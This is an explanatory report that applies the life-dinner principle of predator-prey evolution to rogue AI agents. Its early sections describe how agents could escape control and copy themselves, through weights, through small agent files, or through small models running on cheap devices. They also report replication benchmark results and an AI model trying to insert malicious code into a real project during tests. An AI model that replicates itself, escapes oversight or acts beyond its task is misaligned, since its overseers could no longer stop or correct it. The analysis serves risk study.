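# The life-dinner principle and which side gains from an arms race with rogue AI

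## What is the life-dinner principle, and what is a rogue AI?

The life-dinner principle is a hypothesis in evolutionary biology about contests between species, such as predators and their prey. It holds that the side that loses more by failing in an encounter is under stronger selection and so tends to get ahead. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs named the principle in *Arms races between and within species* (1979) and gave its standard example, a fox chasing a rabbit. A rabbit that loses the chase dies, while a fox that loses goes without a meal.

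A similar imbalance exists between rogue AI agents and the people who try to stop them. A rogue AI agent is an AI program that runs, and may copy itself, outside the control of any responsible person. If defenders find such an agent, they delete it. If they miss it, the harm to them is often small, e.g., a stolen account or a larger computing bill. On a simple reading of the principle, rogue agents would be the rabbits and would tend to improve faster than the defences against them. That reading makes assumptions about how selection works and what rogue agents are.

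### The rabbit and the fox

The example goes back to Aesop. In the passage that Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle* entry quotes from the 1979 paper, the rabbit outruns the fox because he is "running for his life", while the fox risks only a meal. Dawkins and Krebs then restate the point as a hypothesis about heredity. Because the "penalty of failure" differs between the two animals, a mutation that makes foxes slower might persist for longer than a comparable mutation could in rabbits.

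An individual's *fitness* is roughly the number of descendants it can expect to leave. *Selection* occurs when individuals differ in fitness because of traits that their offspring inherit, and it makes the traits of the fitter individuals more common. The *strength of selection* on a trait is the proportional gain in fitness that comes with a small improvement in that trait. If slightly faster rabbits leave 10% more young than the average rabbit, and slightly faster foxes leave 2% more than the average fox, then selection on speed is five times as strong in rabbits. A *lineage* is a line of ancestors and descendants, and one lineage out-evolves another when its adaptations improve faster.

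An *arms race* needs two lineages. Each side's adaptations create pressure for counter-adaptations on the other, which may lead to runaway escalation. If foxes become faster, slow rabbits die sooner and selection for speed among rabbits grows stronger. Once the rabbits are faster, slow foxes go hungry more often. Predators and prey are in an asymmetric race because one side evolves means of attack and the other means of defence. Forest trees that grow tall to overtop their neighbours are in a symmetric one. A contest in which rogue agents hide and defenders search for them would also be asymmetric.

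In *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), Dawkins distinguishes a hunt from an arms race. A hunt is a brief chase between a particular cheetah and a particular gazelle. The arms race takes place over many generations, as both species evolve better equipment for such hunts. An individual animal can take part only in the hunt. Genes for longer legs become more common among gazelles because the animals that carry them leave more young, not because individual gazelles run hard. More speed is not always better, because material that goes into leg muscle cannot go into offspring, and long thin legs break more easily. Where predators are scarce, the most successful gazelles therefore have somewhat shorter legs.

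Some invented figures show how a difference too small to notice in a single chase adds up over generations, faster in rabbits than in foxes. Suppose that a rabbit meets a fox ten times before it breeds and escapes 95% of the time. Its chance of surviving all ten meetings is about 60%. A mutation that slows rabbits slightly and lowers their chance of escape to 94% lowers that figure to about 54%, so rabbits with the mutation leave about a tenth fewer young. Suppose also that a similar mutation in foxes makes them miss some meals and raise 2% fewer cubs as a result. If the slow and normal types start out equally common in both species and always breed true, then after twenty generations the slow type makes up about 11% of the rabbits and about 40% of the foxes.

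Much in this example depends on the 2%, which is an assumption. Dawkins and Krebs accepted that foxes that fail often enough starve, but thought the principle still held because such a fox may breed before it dies. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, object that the 1979 paper sometimes conflates two claims. The first, which hardly anyone would dispute, is that failing once harms the prey more than it harms the predator. The second is that selection on the prey is therefore stronger, which follows only under further conditions. One of these is that the two sides meet often enough, since a population adapts little to an opponent its members seldom meet (the rare-enemy principle).

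The hypothesis depends on differences in reproduction, not on motive, although the phrase "running for his life" also suggests that the rabbit runs faster because it is more afraid. Even if rabbits felt no fear and made no more effort than foxes, they would still be under strong selection for speed if slow rabbits left fewer young. Dawkins makes the general point that the advantages and disadvantages of speed take effect through natural selection, which changes how common the alternative genes are, and not through individual animals weighing them.

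The same holds for software. The principle depends on whether the copies of an AI agent that escape deletion leave more copies than the rest, and whether the new copies inherit whatever helped the old ones escape. The agent doesn't have to want to keep running. An agent that reasons about how to avoid deletion and then moves to another server is doing what the rabbit does in the chase. Its cleverness affects the outcome of that encounter, but contributes to the arms race only if its descendants are cleverer, or better hidden, than their ancestors were. Agents that can rewrite themselves complicate this distinction, since they can improve by planning as well as by selection.

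### What makes an agent rogue

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) combined with software that lets it act, for example by running commands, sending messages or using accounts. Most agents work for someone who can stop them. In this report, an agent is rogue when no person responsible for it can stop it, either because it escaped its operator or because someone deliberately released it and left it to run on its own. An agent that a thief directs through a burglary is not rogue, because the thief can call it off.

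News coverage in 2026 has used "rogue" more loosely. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes between agents that break into someone else's systems, break out of the environment in which their developers run them, escape fully, or infiltrate an organisation from within. Break-ins and break-outs have both happened. The best-known case is the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, in spring and summer 2026. Full escape and infiltration were still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October. Full escape matters most for an arms race over many generations, because an agent that breaks out briefly before its operator shuts it down may do serious damage but leaves no descendants.

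The abilities that a full escape would require have an older name, "autonomous replication and adaptation". Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, then at the Alignment Research Center, introduced the term for an agent's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to novel challenges. "Adaptation" here means that one agent copes with a problem it has not met before. In biology, the word refers to a change in a population over generations. An agent could be very good at coping with new problems even if no lineage of agents had ever adapted in the biological sense.

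An agent can copy itself in two ways. The first is to copy the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills a terabyte. Uploading it over a slow home connection, at 10 megabits per second, would take more than nine days. The copy then needs hardware powerful enough to run it, and the companies that own the strongest models guard their weights.

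The second way is for an agent to copy its own files and leave the model where it is. Agents built on the open-source framework OpenClaw, for example, consist of a few text files, which describe the agent's character and instructions, and a freely available program that sends this text to a language model on a company's servers. The files that distinguish one such agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, a twenty-millionth of a terabyte, and the same slow connection would carry them in a fraction of a second. To copy itself, the agent has to put the files on another machine and start the framework there. It can do this without stealing anything that a company guards, but someone has to pay for the server and for the use of the model. The company that runs the model can also refuse to serve the agent, which then has to find another supplier.

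The two ways also differ in what the copies inherit. Anyone, including the agent itself, can edit a text file, and the edited version will usually still run. Useful changes to a model's weights take further training, which needs data and a fair amount of computing power. Agents that copy only text would therefore vary more between copies, and selection requires variation. But editing the text doesn't make the underlying model more capable, so a lineage of such agents can improve only as far as the models it can access allow.

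A rogue AI that runs on a small model might not need a data centre. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied whether models of 30 billion weights or fewer could copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. At two bytes per weight, a model of that size fills at most 60 gigabytes. In their tests, a model with 9 billion weights got itself running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. A replicator of this kind might take days to double in number, but it would not depend on a company willing to serve it, and nobody could switch it off from one central point.

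A copy is one running instance of an agent. A lineage is a copy together with its descendants, including those whose files or weights have changed. A lineage ends only when defenders have deleted every copy in it.

### How close rogue replication has come

Much of the evidence on how well models can replicate comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its benchmark RepliBench (2025) divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The benchmark's 86 tasks cover these parts separately. Models from early 2025 could set up servers with cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy out weights where the security was simple. They had trouble passing financial and cloud companies' identity checks and setting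 up copies that would last.

AISI explains that a model that cannot do all the separate tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but one that can do each of them may still fail to carry out the whole sequence. Errors accumulate over successive steps. In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) describes an experiment with an AI agent that spreads from machine to machine. The agent found weaknesses in about 80% of cases, exploited about 53% of those it found, and then copied itself successfully in 88% of the cases where it had exploited one, with some ready-made tools to help with the copying. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 37% for a complete attack.

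Scores on such tests have risen quickly. The success rate on AISI's replication tests went from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, ran the complete sequence in a laboratory setting. Within twelve months, the best result there rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. These figures come from simplified environments that the experimenters built. AISI noted this limitation in its own results from the third quarter of 2025, and judged that models would probably still fail under real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers.

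Making a copy is thus easier than keeping it running while somebody is looking for it, which is a separate ability. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 that agents inside AI companies could start small rogue deployments but could not sustain them against a determined investigation.

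Five months later, the outlook for small models had changed somewhat. Zhou and Freeman found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the entire replication sequence in simplified tests, while models of 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models continued to improve at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small replicators might become possible soon afterwards. This is an extrapolation. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the paper on the present situation: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

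There is less evidence on whether agents would try to replicate without instructions. AISI wrote in its December 2025 trends report that there was no sign yet of models attempting this spontaneously. In August 2026 it published a review of 122 test runs with seven models, in which it counted 19 actions outside the scope of the task (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the filters against cyber misuse, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. None of the actions was an attempt at replication, but they do show models pursuing a task by means that nobody had approved.

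By October 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a self-sustaining population of rogue agents, one that obtains its own computing power and replaces the copies it loses. So there is no record of how such a population and its opponents change in response to each other, and any claim about which side would get ahead has to draw on biology, older self-spreading software and experiments.

### From foxes to software

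No published study appears to apply the life-dinner principle by name to rogue AI, though general ecological comparisons are fairly common. Clark expects the internet to become a complex ecology of attacking and defending agents, and Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, likens an AI escape to the arrival of a foreign species. Neither comparison shows which side adapts faster.

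*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a paper on the economics of cybersecurity, defines an "arms race ratio", *R*, as the marginal effectiveness of the attacker's investment in AI divided by that of the defender's. When *R* is below 1, an extra unit of defensive AI reduces insecurity by more than an extra unit of offensive AI increases it. This ratio compares what each side gets for its effort, whereas the life-dinner principle concerns how much pressure each side is under to improve. Defenders might therefore get more for every dollar and still fall behind because they seldom have reason to spend one.

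The principle would therefore apply to rogue AI only under several conditions. Rogue agents would have to differ in ways that their copies inherit and that affect which copies survive. Deletion would have to harm a rogue lineage proportionally more than a missed detection harms the defenders, which is not obvious when the lineage has thousands of copies. The defenders are mostly companies and agencies, which do not reproduce and rarely shut down over one failure. After reading about an attack, they buy better tools or decide that doing so is not worth the money. The principle would also have to hold for rabbits and foxes, which biologists have disputed.

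## Does having more to lose make a side adapt faster?

In the invented example of rabbits and foxes, a mutation that slightly slowed a rabbit reduced its number of young by about a tenth, because it met a fox ten times before it bred. If there were ten times as many rabbits for every fox, a rabbit would meet a fox only once before it bred, and the same mutation would leave it with only about 1% fewer young. A similar mutation reduced a fox's number of young by 2%, so selection for speed would now be stronger in foxes, even though the chase would be the same and a rabbit that lost it would still die.

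The life-dinner principle therefore requires that a larger loss per encounter produce stronger selection, and that stronger selection produce faster adaptation. McLean and colleagues tested the first requirement with two mathematical models, one of lifespans and one of running speeds, and found that the conditions under which it holds are not necessarily the most likely ones in nature.

### How strong is selection on each side?

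The lifespan model has Nx prey and Ny predators (x marks prey and y marks predators throughout). Each predator makes *a* attacks per unit of time, each on a randomly chosen prey animal, and each attack ends in capture with probability *p*. A trait better than the species average lowers *p* for prey and raises it for predators.

Animals of both species also die from causes unrelated to the contest, such as disease, at constant rates μx and μy. These deaths are *non-selective*. The *selective* deaths are those of prey that are caught and of predators that starve or die in accidents because hunger made them take more risks.

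In this model, an animal's fitness is its expected lifespan. Whenever an animal dies, an offspring of some living animal immediately replaces it, so population sizes stay constant and an animal that lives twice as long leaves twice as many descendants on average. If the death rate does not change with age, expected lifespan is 1 divided by that rate, so an animal with a death rate of 2 per year lives half a year on average.

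The predators together make a·Ny attacks per unit of time. These fall on Nx prey, so each prey animal faces a·Ny/Nx attacks, of which a fraction *p* are fatal. Adding the other causes of death gives an expected lifespan of

Wx = 1 / (μx + a·p·Ny/Nx)

The strength of selection is the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in *p* in the helpful direction, which for prey is downwards. Differentiating Wx with respect to *p*, dividing by Wx and reversing the sign gives

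Sx = a·Ny / (μx·Nx + a·p·Ny)

If Sx is 0.67, a prey animal that dies in 49% of attacks, rather than the average 50%, can expect to live about 0.67% longer than average.

A predator makes a·p captures per unit of time. McLean and colleagues assume that it starves at a rate of b/(a·p), where *b* measures how sensitive predators are to missed meals. Halving a predator's catch doubles its risk of starving, which matters a great deal to one that already catches little and much less to one that catches most of what it chases. The "dinner" in the life-dinner principle corresponds to a low *b*, since predators with a low *b* can fail many times before they die. Their expected lifespan and the strength of selection on them are

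Wy = 1 / (μy + b/(a·p))

Sy = b / (b·p + μy·a·p²)

Setting Sx greater than Sy and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves the condition for stronger selection on prey:

b < (a·p)² · (Ny/Nx) · (μy/μx)

Dawkins and Krebs were right that a low *b* favours the prey, but how low it has to be depends on six other quantities. The condition is easiest to meet where predators are numerous, attack often, usually succeed and mostly die of something other than hunger. It is hardest to meet where prey are numerous or often die of causes other than predation.

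### The share of deaths that the contest causes

The two formulas for selection look unrelated. A rearrangement that does not appear in the paper puts them into the same form:

Sx = (1/p) × (a·p·Ny/Nx) / (μx + a·p·Ny/Nx)

Sy = (1/p) × (b/(a·p)) / (μy + b/(a·p))

In each line, the fraction on the right is the rate of selective deaths divided by the rate of all deaths, which is the share of that side's deaths that are selective. The strength of selection on each side is therefore 1/*p* times this share. Since *p* is the same for both, selection is stronger on the side where the contest causes a larger share of deaths.

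A small improvement in escaping or hunting matters more when capture or starvation causes a larger share of deaths. Suppose a prey animal becomes 1% less likely than others of its species to die in an attack, so its rate of death by capture falls by 1%. If captures cause half of all prey deaths, its total death rate falls by 0.5%. If they cause one death in twenty, it falls by only 0.05%. Similarly, a predator that catches 1% more prey lowers its risk of starving by about 1%, which adds little to its lifespan if few predators starve.

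For example, let a = 1, p = 0.5, μx = μy = 1 and b = 0.1. Predators starve at a rate of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and die of other causes at a rate of 1, so starvation causes a sixth of their deaths, however many prey there are. The share of prey deaths that predators cause does depend on population sizes.

| Prey per predator | Share of prey deaths due to capture | Selection on prey (Sx) | Share of predator deaths due to starvation | Selection on predators (Sy) |
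|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.67 | 17% | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 17% | 0.33 | 17% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 0.095 | 17% | 0.33 |

When predators and prey are equally numerous, selection is twice as strong on the prey, as the life-dinner principle would suggest. At 2.5 prey per predator, selection is equally strong on both. At ten, it is about three and a half times as strong on the predators, even though capture is just as deadly, because about nine prey in ten die of something else before any predator attacks them. A higher death rate from other causes can also reverse the result when the populations are equal. If μx, the prey's death rate from those causes, is 5 instead of 1, the strength of selection on prey, Sx, falls to 0.18, which is below the figure for predators.

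McLean and colleagues treat separately the case in which only the contest kills either side. All deaths are then selective, and Sx and Sy both equal 1/p, whatever the value of *b*, even though predators with a low *b* can survive many more failures. With a = 1 and p = 0.5, predators live for 5 units of time on average if *b* is 0.1, and for 50 if *b* is 0.01. Raising *p* from 0.50 to 0.51 lengthens those lifespans to 5.1 and 51, a gain of 2% in both cases. A hardy predator competes for descendants with other members of its own species, which are just as hardy, so its tolerance of failure does not protect it against rivals that fail less often. The harm from a single failure therefore affects selection only indirectly, by changing the share of deaths that the contest causes.

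The exact form of the rule depends on how hunting success is assumed to affect starvation. If the risk of starving were instead proportional to the square of 1/(a·p), a 1% larger catch would cut it by about 2%, and each death from starvation would count twice in the comparison.

The rule also requires excluding deaths that don't change how many young an animal has. Predators often take old or sick animals, some of which would have died before breeding anyway. Killing these animals may cause little selection, even if many die, because escaping would not have given them more young. Counting deletions of rogue agents would raise a similar problem if some of the deleted copies were about to lose their servers for lack of money.

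### Rare enemies

The reversal at ten prey per predator is an example of the rare-enemy principle. Dawkins, one of the two people behind the life-dinner principle, set out this main rival to it in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). The two principles favour opposite sides when prey outnumber their predators, as they usually do, often substantially. Other biologists had noticed the contradiction, but McLean and colleagues knew of no earlier formal model comparing the two principles.

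Whether predators count as rare depends on how often they attack as well as how many there are. A few predators that hunt all day may be a common danger to each prey animal, since the prey's side of the model contains the product a·Ny and not Ny alone. If a predator hardly ever turns up, it doesn't matter how deadly it is when it does.

Catania's *Tentacled snakes* describes a predator of this sort. The tentacled snake eats only fish, which have a very fast escape reflex. When a predator strikes from one side, the sound and the movement of the water usually trigger a giant nerve cell on that side of the fish's brain. Within one or two milliseconds the cell sends a command to turn away, and after that the fish cannot change course. The snake lies motionless in the shape of a J until a fish swims between its head and its neck. It then moves its neck on the far side of the fish, which flees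 from the neck and often swims straight into the snake's mouth. If the fish is at a right angle to the jaws, the snake strikes at the place where the fish's head is about to be. Newborn snakes that have never hunted live fish can already do this.

The fish risks its life in these encounters and the snake only a meal, yet fish have evolved no defence against the trick. Catania's explanation is that fish have to escape many other predators, and turning away from the disturbance works best against those. If tentacled snakes became the dominant predator, which he thinks unlikely, he would expect a counter-adaptation. Fish occasionally turn the "wrong" way, which saves some of them from the snake. Selection could favour this tendency if it is heritable, but the snake is too rare for that to matter much.

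### When running speeds evolve

The lifespan model gives the strength of selection at one moment, with *p* fixed. To see where an arms race leads, McLean and colleagues built a second model in which both species evolve a trait they describe as running speed. Speeds within each species follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the faster animal wins every encounter, so *p* depends only on the gap between the two average speeds. It is 0.5 when the averages are equal, lower when prey are ahead and higher when predators are ahead. A lead of one standard deviation gives predators a success rate of 76%, and a lead of four gives them 99.8%.

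Extra speed matters most when the two species are equally fast, because many chases are then close. If the prey species speeds up by a tenth of a standard deviation, *p* falls by about 2.8 percentage points when the two are equally fast, but by less than a tenth of a point when predators are four standard deviations faster. A large gap weakens the effect of extra speed for both the slower and the faster species. When almost any predator can outrun the prey, how long a prey animal survives and breeds depends mostly on how soon a predator happens to find it.

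In many of the numerical runs, both species kept getting faster but came to do so at the same pace, even when one had an early lead. The gap between their speeds and the value of *p* then both stopped changing. *p* settled above 0.5 where prey greatly outnumbered predators, and below 0.5 where they did not. Either species could end up ahead, and it was not always the one with shorter generations.

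The lifespan model's condition gives a rough idea of where such a race settles. If the species have the same heritable variation and the same background death rate, they should keep pace when selection on them is equally strong. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, that happens at a *p* of about 0.32 when there is one prey per predator, 0.5 when there are 2.5, and 1 when there are ten. If *p* rises above the balance point, selection becomes stronger on prey than on predators and pushes *p* back down.

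In this model, predators can come to win almost every encounter, but prey cannot. When predators seldom catch anything, many of them starve, and a slightly better hunter gains a lot. In the worked example with equal numbers, a fall in *p* from 0.5 to 0.1 raises Sy from 0.33 to 5, but Sx only from 0.67 to 0.91. Speed has less effect on capture when the gap is wide, but the increase in Sy more than makes up for this, so predators improve and *p* rises again. Prey that lose nearly every encounter may not face comparable pressure if encounters are rare.

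AlphaGalileo's *Bigger, faster, but still outfoxed*, a press release about research at the University of Amsterdam, reports that prey often escape faster predators because a predator needs a fraction of a second to react when its prey turns. Prey might always have had this advantage, so a predator success rate below 50% is weak evidence that prey have evolved further than their predators.

### What the models leave out

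Both models hold population sizes constant, but in nature an adaptation on one side can change how often the two sides meet. Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, point out that if better predators make prey scarcer, encounters may become so infrequent that the prey no longer need to respond. Better-defended prey may become more numerous, and predators then find them more often, which can make up for the extra failed attacks. In both cases one side has adapted without putting the other under pressure to follow, so there may be no arms race.

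These models also assume that speed has no drawbacks, so both species can keep getting faster forever. Drawbacks like those of longer legs for gazelles can stop the escalation, and if they are greater for one side, they can change which side is ahead when it stops. Dawkins and Krebs discussed the drawbacks of adaptations but assumed that they would not change the relative strength of selection on predators and prey.

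Measuring fitness by lifespan probably understates selection on predators. In the lifespan model, a hungry predator breeds at the same rate as a well-fed one until it dies. A real fox that misses meals may raise fewer cubs long before it starves, as in the example at the start of this section. Foxes would then be under selection for speed even if none ever starved. A fuller version of the share-of-deaths rule would count lost offspring as well as deaths.

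The model makes other simplifications. Its predators pick their victims at random, whereas real ones often choose prey that look weak. They also attack at a fixed rate, although a real predator that has just failed may well try again sooner. Each side is a single species, so the model does not cover a defence that works against several predators at once. McLean and colleagues conclude that the life-dinner principle has some validity "all else being equal", but that other features of the contest easily override it.

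### From strong selection to fast adaptation

The second step of the principle, from strong selection to fast adaptation, also has conditions, including heritable variation. If every rabbit had the same genes for speed, foxes could catch the slower half of each generation without making the next one any faster.

In the simplest models of inheritance, the average value of a trait changes each generation by the strength of selection on it multiplied by the heritable part of its variance. In the worked example with equal numbers, selection was 0.67 on prey and 0.33 on predators. If the predators had three times as much heritable variation in speed, they would improve one and a half times as fast as the prey per generation. But if prey generations were half as long as predator generations, the prey would again improve faster over time. Brodie and Brodie objected to the life-dinner principle in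 1999 because strong selection may remove the less successful genes, leaving the side under stronger selection with less variation to select from.

Queller and Strassmann use the term *evolvability* for the ability to evolve changes that help in a conflict, and discuss four sources of it. The most general is the supply of new variants. Large populations, short generations, many genes and high mutation rates all increase this supply, and pathogens usually have most of these advantages over their hosts. Hosts partly make up for this through sex, which reshuffles their genes. The supply of variants also partly counteracts the rare-enemy principle. Abundant prey are under weak selection from rare predators, but a useful mutation has more prey in which it might occur. The speed model leaves out this advantage because it gives both species the same amount of variation.

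A side also evolves more readily if the conflict has large effects on its fitness. Queller and Strassmann treat the life-dinner and rare-enemy principles as examples of this. They question the life-dinner principle because a predator's success over all its encounters could also be a matter of life or death, and they call the rare-enemy principle "probably sounder". The models that McLean and colleagues published six years later mostly support that judgement, although the life-dinner principle still predicts the winner when the two sides are similar in number and predators rarely starve.

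Other demands on an organism can weaken the effect of a conflict on its evolution. In one species of social amoeba, starving cells gather into a body in which some die to form a stalk and the rest become spores. A mutation that makes cells ignore the signal to become stalk also keeps them out of the spores, so it fails as a way to cheat. Fish that met tentacled snakes more often would have a similar problem, because a reflex that turned them towards a disturbance would help against the snake but be fatal with most other predators. Queller and Strassmann suspect that traits involved in conflicts evolve fastest when they have few connections to the rest of the body, as with the placenta.

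The last source is earlier experience with similar opponents. The brown tree snake had long hunted birds when it reached Guam, where the birds had no recent history with snakes, and it devastated them. With cancer, the defending side has the experience, because each cancer starts evolving anew in a single body, while the body's defences evolved over many generations.

If two sides are otherwise equal, stronger selection helps. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, studied this with a simple game between two populations in which every individual is one of two types. Members of one population, like parasites, do well when they match their opponent's type, while members of the other, like hosts, do well when they don't. Whenever one population is losing, a mutant of its other type has an advantage and spreads, which puts the opposing population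 under pressure to change.

Veller and colleagues varied generation time, mutation rate, population size and the intensity of selection one at a time. In the long run, the population that evolved faster did better in every case. In the first 50 generations, population size and the intensity of selection had the largest effects, while mutation rate made no visible difference. In one comparison, both populations had 50 members and selection was ten times as intense in one of them, which could represent that side having more at stake.

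The lead in this game keeps changing hands, so a side's advantage is the share of time it spends ahead. Suppose selection is strong and one population, when it is losing, usually waits 10 generations for a useful mutant to appear and spread, while its opponent waits 100 when it is losing. The faster population will be ahead for about 100 of every 110 generations, or 91% of the time.

### Why the slower side sometimes gains

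Slow evolution can also be an advantage in a different kind of relationship, mutualism, in which both species benefit. *The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) found that the species that evolves more slowly in a mutualism is likely to get the larger share of the benefits. The name plays on the Red Queen of *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name for races in which both sides keep adapting and neither gains much ground.

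For example, two species of poisonous butterfly that live in the same area both gain from sharing a warning pattern, because predators then have only one pattern to learn. But each would do better if the shared pattern were its own. If one species changes slowly, the other gains by evolving to resemble it, and the slow species keeps its pattern. In a book chapter on the same effect, Bergstrom and Lachmann compare this to bargaining with one's hands tied, where a party that cannot give way may get the better deal.

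The effect does not always hold even in mutualisms. Veller and colleagues found that it depends on the pay-offs and the length of time considered, and that in the long run it comes mainly from weaker selection rather than slower breeding or fewer mutations. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) reports that faster evolution may be better when many individuals interact at once, even where slower evolution would be better between two.

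A species in a mutualism evolves to accept an arrangement that favours its partner because that is still better for it than no arrangement. No such arrangement benefits both predators and prey. If the prey stop adapting, the predators gain nothing from restraint, and any mutation that makes a predator better at catching prey can spread without the prey evolving a defence.

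## In nature, do the hunted stay ahead of their hunters?

Most attacks by predators fail, and biologists often explain this by the life-dinner principle. Humphreys and Ruxton collected examples in *The Dicey Dinner Dilemma* (2020). One species of sea star catches and eats fewer than 2% of the moving snails and chitons it goes after. A crab spider catches 1.6% of its preferred prey, bumblebees, and Forster's terns catch a fish on 24% of their dives. Even lions usually fail more often than they succeed after detecting prey. Many animals also carry scars from attacks they survived, including almost three quarters of the bottlenose dolphins in a survey of Shark Bay, Western Australia.

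These low success rates are poor evidence that selection on predators is weak. The argument for weak selection is that predators under as much pressure as their prey would have become better at catching them. But a predator only needs enough food, and it can get that from many low-effort attempts as well as from a few that are more likely to succeed. A tern that dives 100 times with a success rate of 24% catches as many fish as one that dives 30 times with a success rate of 80%.

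### Attacks that predators break off

Humphreys and Ruxton suggest that predators may also fail because they give up chases that could injure them. In their model, a chase reaches a fork where one path is safe and the other is dangerous for both animals, for example because the footing is poor. If the prey takes the safe path, the predator follows and catches it with probability Cs. If the prey takes the dangerous path, it dies in an accident with probability Ca, whether or not the predator follows. A predator that follows also has an independent probability Cp of catching the prey, and can eat it whichever way it dies.

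The predator's chance of a meal on the dangerous path is therefore Ca + Cp − Ca·Cp. If a meal adds *B* to the predator's fitness and the risk of injury takes away *Q*, the predator should give up when

Ca + Cp − Ca·Cp < Q/B

If the predator is going to give up, the prey should take the dangerous path whenever Ca is less than Cs.

For example, let Cs = 0.5, Ca = 0.1 and Cp = 0.3. A predator that follows has a 37% chance of a meal. If the risk of injury reduces its fitness by 40% of what a meal would add, it does better to stop. The prey has then lowered its risk of death from 50% to 10% by taking the dangerous path. Both animals have made their best choice and neither species is behind in the arms race, but an observer would record a failed attack.

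The contrast between a life and a dinner matters in this model too, because the prey has more to lose and so accepts more danger than the predator. But the contrast affects what the animals do in a single chase and does not require either species to evolve faster.

McLean and colleagues point out that predators should be still more cautious where prey outnumber them, because each predator then takes part in more chases than each prey animal does, and its risks add up. A 1% chance of a crippling injury per chase becomes a 63% chance of injury over 100 chases, but only about 5% over five.

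This explanation assumes that prey have time to respond once an attack has begun and that the predator can decide to stop. It therefore cannot explain why some pitcher plants catch only 1–2% of the insects that visit them, since a plant cannot decide to stop an attack. There is also little evidence on how much injuries harm predators. Mukherjee and Heithaus (2013), in *Dangerous prey and daring predators*, found that predators in some systems are often injured while hunting, sometimes fatally, but that researchers had rarely documented this. Humphreys and Ruxton present no field data of their own, and they say the main empirical problem is distinguishing predators that were unwilling to continue an attack from those that were unable to.

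### Faster hunters and tighter turns

Success rates depend on both what animals can do and what they choose to do. Wilson, Hubel and colleagues (2018), in *Biomechanics of predator–prey arms race in lion, zebra, cheetah and impala*, measured physical ability more directly. They studied two pairs of predator and prey in northern Botswana, cheetahs with impala and lions with zebras. Collars with satellite positioning and motion sensors recorded the speed and direction of 28 wild animals, stride by stride, in more than 5,500 runs. The team also took small muscle samples from the animals' hind legs and measured the power of 174 single fibres in the laboratory.

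The predators did better on every measure in the table. To exclude outliers, each movement figure is the value that the species exceeded in only 2% of the strides analysed.

| Measure | Cheetah's lead over impala | Lion's lead over zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the stronger muscle fibres | 19% | 20% |
| Speed | 44% | 31% |
| Acceleration | 50% | 24% |
| Deceleration | 73% | 70% |
| Turning | 15% | 10% |

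The difference in muscle power was statistically significant for lions and zebras but not for cheetahs and impala taken alone. Any one prey animal is seldom hunted, so prey run flat out less often than predators, and the collars could have missed some of their best efforts. Wilson and colleagues checked for this and concluded that they had captured the highest values.

Wilson and colleagues simulated the last two strides of a hunt to see how slower prey can still escape by turning. In the simulation, the predator responded one stride late, and the chance of capture was the share of the area within the prey's reach that the predator could also reach. Prey running at top speed did badly because they could not accelerate any further, which made their next position easy to predict. Prey running more slowly had more directions open to them.

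Slower animals can also turn more tightly. The radius of a turn equals the square of the animal's speed divided by its sideways acceleration. An impala running at 10 metres per second, with a sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, can turn with a radius of 10 metres. A cheetah that arrives at 14 metres per second with 15% more sideways acceleration needs about 17 metres, so it cannot follow the impala's tightest turn at that speed. According to *Cheetahs, Acinonyx jubatus, balance turn capacity with pace when chasing prey* (2013), cheetahs first sprint to close the gap and then slow down to follow the prey's turns. This may be why the predators' lead is largest in deceleration.

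Predators are better athletes than their prey, but the prey often get away, so which side is ahead depends on what one measures. Wilson and colleagues argue that a pursuit predator has to be more athletic than its prey to catch enough of them. In their simulation, the number of hunts needed for a kill rose steeply once a predator's ability to accelerate fell below about 80% of its real value. A cheetah that was only as athletic as an impala might starve, so its greater athleticism does not show that the impala has lost the race.

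Other demands also contribute to the gap. Zebras and impala run with a gut full of plants, while carnivores hunt on an empty stomach. Slower muscle fibres use less energy, which helps animals that have to travel far for food and water. The measurements cover only living animals, so they cannot show whether the ancestors of cheetahs or of impala improved faster.

### Rates of evolution in food webs

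Evidence about rates of evolution has to come from comparing related species. McLean and colleagues cite three studies of food webs, which are records of which species eat which others. The studies include *The signature of phylogenetic constraints on food-web structure* (Bersier and Kehrli, 2008) and *Food Webs* (Rossberg, Matsuda and colleagues, 2006). McLean and colleagues read the three studies as showing that the traits species use to obtain food typically evolve much faster than the traits that make them vulnerable to being eaten. If the life-dinner principle held everywhere, it would predict the opposite.

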